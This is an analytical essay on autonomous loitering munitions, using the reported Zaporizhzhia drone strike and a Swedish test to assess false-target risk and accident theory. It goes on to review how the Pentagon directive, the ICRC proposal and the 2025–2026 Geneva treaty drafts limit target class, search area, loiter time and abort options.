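The missing antennas are better evidence than the radio silence that no operator could intervene. A drone that transmits nothing could in principle still receive an abort command if it had an antenna, though the operator would have no video from the drone. Before the strike, Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna, so the missing antennas probably weren't a one-off or the result of crash damage.

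The largest gap in the evidence concerns the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia and exploded. Ukrainian officials said specialists had read its computer, but the two wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones. Some drones in the attack had failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. It matters little which drones reporters saw if all of them carried the same software, but in an experimental programme the crews may have been comparing different versions.

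Bondar's claim is limited to civilians and Russian drones, which makes it narrower than some headlines suggested. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts whose view has the same limits. They believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

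Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian response. Nvidia said that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that resellers offer used ones, and that it can't track them after a sale. The company could confirm what the computer was, but not what software it had run.

This evidence is still much stronger than the UN panel's paragraph about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because specialists in Zaporizhzhia could examine recovered computers. The drone was likely flying without an operator, and it was fairly likely looking for propane tanks. The reason it hit the building is much less certain.

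### The search area and the route

A very small search area should make a false-target attack unlikely. Suppose the drone looked for tanks only within 200 metres of the station, an area of about 0.13 square kilometres. With the values from the earlier examples (an α of 0.01 wrong attacks per square kilometre and a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real target), the chance of a false-target attack would be below 0.1 per cent. In a city with enough misleading objects to make α 100 times higher, it would be only about 7 per cent.

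According to the reports, the three deaths resulted from a collision with a building on the way to the target, not from a false-target attack. The formula doesn't include collisions. The search area limits only where a weapon may look for a target, so the weapon can still crash outside it.

An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need more than eight minutes to cover 14 kilometres, and would cross a search area 400 metres wide in about 14 seconds. For the rest of the flight, it would carry a live warhead over people outside the area. A planner who wants to protect them has to choose the route and height as carefully as the search area, and needs a record of the buildings along the route. Ukrainian investigators found terrain images in the computer, but images taken from above may not show how tall buildings are.

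### A narrow class of civilian objects

The target class was apparently narrow too, since propane tanks are a far smaller category than vehicles. The Harpy benefited from a narrow class because few objects could trigger an attack and nearly all of those were military equipment. A class of propane tanks also leaves few objects that could trigger an attack, but the tanks belong to a civilian business, and people stand near them all day.

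Better recognition would not have made this attack safer for anyone at the station. A direct hit on a propane tank would have counted as a success in the false-target calculation, but it might have killed more people than the collision did, because the tank could have exploded as well.

Investigators who find a label such as "propane tank" in the drone's code can tell what the developers wanted the software to recognise, but not which features it relies on. The software might also accept a road tanker, a water boiler or any other pale cylinder. To find out, an engineer has to show it many different objects and record the results.

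According to Tom's Hardware, people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and the city also has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting may protect a tank but endanger something else, because the false-target formula gives the highest risk when the weapon finds no real target, as happens when the tank is hidden. The drone might then attack a weaker match, or fly on until its battery ran out and crash in the city. Which it did would depend on a stored rule that the Russian developers have not published.

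### No one who could stop it

The drone had no antenna, so an operator could not abort the strike after launch, which was the last human decision. Neither Meduza nor The Insider gives a loiter time. If the drone looked for tanks only as it approached the station, people had little time to enter the search area while it was looking. But they could arrive at any time during the flight, after the crew's last decision. Three people could take shelter beside a wall in that time without anyone on the Russian side knowing.

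A video link might have saved them by letting a pilot steer around the building, as pilots of small drones routinely do. A pilot might also have seen people and broken off, but this is doubtful because the crew had already chosen to attack a petrol station, and an abort option protects bystanders only if the operator is willing to use it. Khomenko's *Russian FPV Drone Allegedly Reaches Zaporizhzhia for the First Time* describes an earlier attack in which a drone, reportedly steered by a pilot using video, hit a gas module at another filling station in the city.

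Jamming makes the comparison less clear. If Ukrainian jammers had cut its link over the city, a piloted drone might have crashed into the same building or another one. The launch crew had a military reason to do without a link, and a working link might have failed before the final approach.

### System accident, steering failure or unlawful choice

The simplest explanation is a steering failure. The Insider writes that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building. Wind, a wrong height in the stored route, a weak motor or poor obstacle detection could each have caused this. All are component failures in Perrow's sense.

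The drone could also have hit the wall with every part working. The planned route might have gone around the building, but the software might have turned the drone straight towards a tank as soon as it recognised one. If the building stood between the drone and the tank, correct navigation and correct recognition would together have caused the collision. Dulac and colleagues criticised Perrow for neglecting accidents like this, in which working parts interact unsafely. A recording of the drone's position and camera image in the last few seconds could show which explanation is right.

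Neither version is convincing as a system accident, because anyone planning a low flight through a city can foresee tall buildings. Ding's explanation that developers could have discovered the hazard beforehand fits better. Russia had apparently been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Test flights over an empty range with a few tall structures could have revealed the same weakness without endangering residents.

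The drones sent nothing back, so the launch crew could also learn little from the tests. Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage, the intact drones and the site of the collision, and probably learned more about this failure than the launch crew did.

Choosing a petrol station was a separate human decision. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action, for example by supplying an army with fuel, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of this station.

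The wider pattern of attacks suggests that Russian forces were choosing petrol stations deliberately, which makes it unlikely that the software directed the drones to them by mistake. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* shows the fire after a drone attack on a station near the centre of Kharkiv on 3 July, three days before the Zaporizhzhia strike. It also describes an explosion at a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting. The pattern doesn't prove that each attack was unlawful, because some stations may have supplied the army.

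Each explanation has different consequences for Perrow's chart:

- A steering failure is evidence of tight coupling, because nobody could correct it once the drone was in the air. It says little about interactive complexity.
- A collision between working functions would be some evidence of complexity, and would move drones of this kind further towards the nuclear plant.
- An unlawful choice of target has no place on the chart, because Perrow's theory is about accidents. Changing the weapon's complexity or coupling would not correct a decision to attack civilians.

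The most likely answer combines the first and third. People chose a target that was probably civilian, and a component failure then determined who died. The case supports the claim that weapons without links are tightly coupled, but it can't confirm Perrow's prediction about accidents in complex systems.

### A Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In January 2026, engineers in Sweden tested a drone that also selected its target from trained categories, but under much stricter conditions. The Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software, and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied a low-cost loitering munition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive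 charge. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

People had set the limits of the mission beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. A pilot stood by on a live link and could take over. If the pilot could see which vehicle the software had ranked highest, they had up to two minutes to object between the end of the search and the attack.

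In the LOCAAS calculations, the weapon attacked the first object it accepted. A drone that finishes its search before attacking can instead compare all the candidates and rank them. Suppose it searches 100 square kilometres with the same error rates as before, and any real target the software recognises ranks above every false one.

| | Attack on the first match | Attack on the highest-ranked match |
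|---|---|---|
| False-target attack, real target present | 39% | 6% |
| False-target attack, no real target present | 63% | 63% |

The improvement in the first row is the best possible case, because real software will sometimes give a decoy or a bus the highest score. Ranking makes no difference in the second row because every candidate is false, so the drone also needs a minimum score below which it won't attack anything.

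Ranking also makes the risk to one object depend on others that have no physical connection to it. If the top-ranked vehicle drives out of view, the second becomes the target. An observer therefore needs the scores of all the vehicles to predict which one the drone will attack. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a separately tested system that updates its ranking during the flight and can switch to a higher-priority target without an operator. The switch could happen after the standby pilot has checked the first target and found nothing wrong with it.

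The company calls its software "tightly coupled", meaning that perception, decision and control work closely together. In Perrow's sense, the January test was fairly loosely coupled, because the test arrangements allowed a pilot to intervene. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises autonomy without continuous radio links, and Tom's Hardware reports that the drone did not need communication to complete the mission. An army could therefore use the same system without a link or a pilot, which would make it about as tightly coupled as the Molniya.

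Dropping a charge also made the test easier to supervise than an attack by a typical loitering munition. A drone that drops its weapon can fly home if the pilot rejects every target, so the pilot has no reason to accept a doubtful one just to avoid wasting the aircraft. But the charge can't be recalled after release, just as a diving munition without a link can't be.

One successful attack is weak evidence of reliability. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. Like the Ukrainian tests of September 2026, the attack shows that the software can find a military vehicle but does not measure how often it would reject a civilian one. Scaleout acknowledges that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new target classes will degrade recognition over time, and proposes regular updates.

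### A trained category and the Harpy's list

The modified Molniya searches for a category of object it was trained to recognize and has no link to an operator. Like the Harpy, it gives the operator no way to abort, but it has a different kind of target profile.

| | Harpy | Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, as reported | Swedish test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | List of radar signals | Trained image category, probably propane tanks | Several trained categories, with a ranking |
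| Search area | Wide | Around one petrol station | Inside a boundary that a person drew |
| Search time | Up to hours | Unknown, perhaps seconds | About 200 seconds |
| Abort by an operator | None | None | Standby pilot on a live link |
| What an engineer can check before launch | Every signal on the list | The category's name and the results of tests | The categories, the ranking rule and the results of tests |

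The Molniya is about as tightly coupled as the Harpy. The Harpy may have slightly more slack, because it reportedly breaks off if the radar stops transmitting, while a propane tank targeted by the Molniya has no signal that could be switched off to stop the attack.

The Molniya's interactive complexity falls between that of the Harpy and that of the vehicle-seeker without a link. Its small search area and narrow target class keep the number of possible triggers low. But sunlight, smoke, sheeting and the angle of approach can change what the camera records, and nobody can predict from the code how the software will respond. If GUR's account of the V2U also applies to the Molniya's navigation, one blurred picture could disturb both its course and its choice of target. If the same drone had a wider search area and a class such as "vehicle", it would be close to the vehicle-seeker, in the corner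 of the chart where Perrow expects system accidents.

An army could change a camera-guided drone's target class by loading different software, because a camera records everything in view and developers can train the software to recognize any object for which they have enough pictures. The Harpy's receiver detects only radio emissions, so the Harpy can target only transmitters, even if someone adds other objects to its target list.

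Developers on both sides are exploring wider uses. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces had tested their own self-targeting system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. In September 2026, DroneXL reported a claim by the American AI company Anthropic that a team of Russian freelancers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to build software for swarms of attack drones. The software reportedly selects targets, including people, without giving a human the chance to veto them. The claim concerns software under development and is not evidence of an attack. In October, Hindustan Times still used the Zaporizhzhia strike as its main example of a drone that had picked its own target and killed. In that strike, only the target class and the search area were narrow.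 A target class that includes people would no longer be narrow, and a drone without a link would still have no abort option.

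## 2012 to 2026: the settings in national policy and treaty talks

The US Department of Defense issued rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed international limits in 2021. By December 2025, government experts in Geneva had a draft that covered all four settings. None of these documents gives a numerical limit for search area or loiter time.

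### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from November 2012. Its clause on time, which Work quotes, requires a weapon to complete an attack "in a time frame consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. The department's January 2023 revision added geographic area to this clause, so the search area must also match those intentions.

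The clause guards against a munition that strays or searches for too long, but it doesn't limit the area or search time a commander can choose. A munition that searches 500 square kilometres for six hours complies if its commander intended that search.

Under a separate rule, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself if it loses contact. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The rule prohibits the loss-of-link default that Scharre calls "fail-deadly", but it allows a terminal lock, because the operator selected the target before the link failed.

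Senior officials approve or reject new designs for autonomous weapons. Work stresses that the directive doesn't require a person to approve or watch every attack. Commanders and operators must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Work considers the policy too vague about what that means in combat.

Work also writes that Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, the American munition that searched for vehicles, because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer flight. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Work puts the search area at 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. With the illustrative values used earlier (0.01 wrong attacks per square kilometre and a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real target),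 a search of that size would end in a false-target attack about 53 per cent of the time.

His account may be second-hand, since he worked at a think tank when LOCAAS flew its 2005 test. He also links the decision to the directive's time clause, but the department issued that clause seven years after the test, so it was probably writing down an existing worry.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It also proposed restricting the situations in which armies use them, for example to places without civilians, and requiring human supervision so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

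The ICRC's example of a limit on targets was to allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. This would exclude a petrol station, even one that has become a lawful target by supplying an army. The limit suits software, which can be trained to recognise a petrol station by its appearance but can't determine from that whether the station supplies an army.

| Limit | Pentagon directive | ICRC, 2021 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
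|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | No general limit | No people; for example, only objects that are military by nature | Limited types of target; military objects only |
| Search area | As the commander intends (added in 2023) | Limited | Limited, with a defined perimeter |
| Loiter time | As the commander intends | Limited | Limited |
| Scale | No general limit | Limited | Limited number of attacks |
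| Abort option | End the attack or ask an operator | Supervision and timely intervention by a person | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction |

### The Geneva draft, clause by clause

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a set of "elements" that could become a treaty or something weaker. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains some outright prohibitions, including one on using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The measures on the four settings are weaker because they are worded only as things states "should" do.

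| Clause | Setting | Likely effect on Perrow's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Target class | Lowers interactive complexity if fewer objects can trigger an attack; leaves coupling unchanged |
| Duration | Loiter time | Reduces encounters with newcomers; gives a crew without a link no extra slack |
| Geographical scope | Search area | Lowers complexity if it keeps out new kinds of interaction |
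| Number of engagements | None of the four | Limits the total damage, not complexity or coupling |
| Timely deactivation | Abort option | Loosens coupling if an operator can use it; a link adds connections |
| Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Abort option, sometimes loiter time | Ends a search, but loosens the coupling of a dive only if it can interrupt one |
| Defined perimeter | Search area | Same as geographical scope |
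| Military objects only | Target class | Lowers complexity only if the weapon can tell military objects from others |

Under another clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the flight. This would help to limit complexity, since a crew can't foresee how a weapon will behave if it changes its own limits.

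### Testing the wording

Because the clause on stopping an attack uses "or", it permits a munition that nobody can contact, as long as a timer destroys it when its search ends. The timer limits how long the munition can look for targets, but it won't stop the munition from hitting a bus it is already diving towards. Self-destruction is therefore a poor substitute for an operator who can call off the attack.

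The deactivation half of the clause doesn't mention an operator either, so a software rule might satisfy it. The draft also doesn't define "timely". During a dive, an abort is timely only if the command takes effect before impact. A state could call its weapon compliant because the console has an abort button, even if no operator could press it in time.

The "or" is practical because jamming can take away a human abort at any moment, and the weapon then needs an automatic rule. Requiring a human abort in every case would also prohibit weapons such as the CAPTOR mine, which Work considers very unlikely to attack the wrong target. A stricter clause could require weapons that fly over populated land to have both an operator who can stop the attack while the link works and a mechanism that ends the attack automatically if the link fails. This would rule out using the Harpy over populated land,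 so states that own such weapons would probably resist the clause.

The draft has no specific rule for a lost link, though the Pentagon's directive has had one for semi-autonomous weapons since 2012. A munition might therefore have a working abort command and still select new targets by itself once an enemy jams the link.

Other terms are open to more than one reading:

- **Perimeter.** States should limit the "operation" of a weapon to a defined perimeter. If that means only the search, the flight to the area remains unregulated, and in the Zaporizhzhia strike a drone killed people on the way to its target. If it means the whole flight, the perimeter must include the route.
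- **Military objects.** Soldiers aren't objects, so a literal reading would rule out autonomous attacks on people. The draft doesn't state this prohibition openly.
- **Number of engagements.** For a single-use munition, the limit would matter only if it applied to a whole salvo, and the draft doesn't specify whether it does.
- **"Significantly".** If software extended its search radius by 10 per cent three times, each change might look minor, but the area would grow by 77 per cent.

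Some of these gaps were already controversial. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held in January with observers from campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the convention. Participants questioned the word "significantly" and asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people. They also wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be mandatory instead of recommended.

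### Commanders' judgement or fixed numbers

The strongest reason to let commanders choose the values is that a search area of the same size can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. If an area contains no real target, a weapon that sweeps it once has a 1 − e^(−αA) chance of attacking a false one, where α is the false-target attack rate and A is the area. To keep that chance at or below 5 per cent, the area must be no larger than about 0.051/α. The rates below are illustrative.

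| Wrong attacks per km² | Largest area for a 5% risk | Risk under a universal limit of 5 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, such as empty desert | 51 km² | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.1 km² | 5% |
| 0.1, such as a busy road junction | 0.5 km² | 39% |

A universal limit of five square kilometres would be needlessly strict in the desert and far too loose at the junction. A published time limit could also help the enemy. If every anti-radar munition had to stop searching after 30 minutes, a crew could wait 31 minutes before switching on its radar.

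Work has another argument against requiring a person to supervise every attack. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might do more harm to civilians. His example is persuasive when a person has just identified the vehicles, but much less so when a munition searches for hours, because the crew doesn't know what it will find.

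The main argument for fixed limits is that commanders would otherwise choose the values under pressure in battle. A commander who wants to find a missile launcher has a reason to enlarge the search area, and the people living there have no say. The commander also has to guess α, and a wrong guess can make a dangerous search look safe. A limit that officials set in peacetime doesn't depend on that guess. Investigators can also check a numerical limit against a recovered computer or a launch record more easily than they can check a commander's intentions.

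States have accepted numerical limits before, including under this convention. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. The 2008 convention joins these conditions with "and", whereas the Geneva draft uses "and/or".

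Both sides of the treaty debate can use LOCAAS as evidence. Work cites it as proof that the United States shows restraint without a treaty. But the restraint he describes came from Pentagon leaders, who never fielded the weapon, so no commander ever had to choose its search area or loiter time.

A rule could combine the two approaches by setting maximum values for each kind of terrain and letting commanders choose lower ones. It could also require the crew to record the area, time limit, target profile and expected false-target rate before launch. The December draft already calls for internal investigations of possible violations, and investigators could compare this record with what happened. These measures would make careless choices easier to detect, though they would not reveal an unforeseen interaction in advance.

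### The text of September 2026

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the group's March session wanted a binding requirement for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus in September. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September.

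| Subject | December 2025 draft | Reported change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | The experts removed references to both |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | The experts removed the reference |
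| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that crews understand its abilities and limits | Understanding has to be possible |
| Changes made by the weapon itself | No significant change to its mission without a person | France listed this limit as missing |
| Modified weapons | States should review them again | France listed this review as missing |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is the source for the changes on design and ethics, and it blames late demands from states including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair explained two of the other changes in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session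 on 3 September. He said he deleted the paragraph because "shall" sounded too much like treaty language to some states, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also said that understanding was hard to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that it was possible.

That second change matters for interactive complexity because a weapon that its engineers understand might satisfy the new wording even if the launch crew, who have to anticipate what it will do, do not understand it. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft had already left out most of these words, but on 3 September Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability, so at least the reliability language seems to have been restored and then removed again.

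The limits on targets, duration and area probably survived in some form. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch lists them among the losses. The expert group's 2023 report had already recommended them, and on 3 September the chair described part of the paragraph on such measures as essentially in line with that report. Panama complained, however, that the experts had dropped some of the guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

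The experts settled which weapons the text covers. In an automatic United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A weapon fits the description if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the object, but not if they have chosen a specific group, such as a particular formation of vehicles.

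On that reading, the Harpy is covered no matter how short its list of target radars is. The 40 munitions released over a chosen group of vehicles are probably not covered, which matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons. The wording on capability could also cover munitions that makers advertise as operator-controlled, if they have the "latent capability" that Bode and Watts describe. A limit on loiter time should then restrict only the time in which the weapon may attack by itself, because a limit on all loitering would also cut the time an operator has to check a target.

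The text creates no new legal duties. According to a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, it does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. Turkey accepted it on condition that even the word "must" refers only to obligations a state already has.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states took up the text at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the talks ran past four in the morning, after hours of argument over a few words. Earlier, some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

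The states gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument. According to A News, the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

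Seven states had formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Many more states supported them, but published counts measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. In November, news outlets reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. The ICRC cited 163 states that backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. No majority can force a decision under the convention, because one member can block consensus.

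The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, though the United States and Russia had given different reasons in September. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate also wanted more work on how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Under the Russian approach, each state would continue to choose its own values for all four settings.

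Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also rejected any interpretation of "control" that would require a person to control a weapon directly at all times. The two-year mandate is compatible with both Turkey's position and a treaty, which helps to explain how all the states could accept it.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It repeated the core of its 2021 position, asking states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

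Some observers and former military officials now argue that states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere if the consensus rule keeps blocking them. Supporters of the cluster munitions treaty negotiated elsewhere, and their text included numerical limits. But South Africa and South Korea warned in September against dividing the talks between forums. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could set firm limits on area and time, but it would not bind the states where the Switchblade, the Lancet and the Harpy are made.
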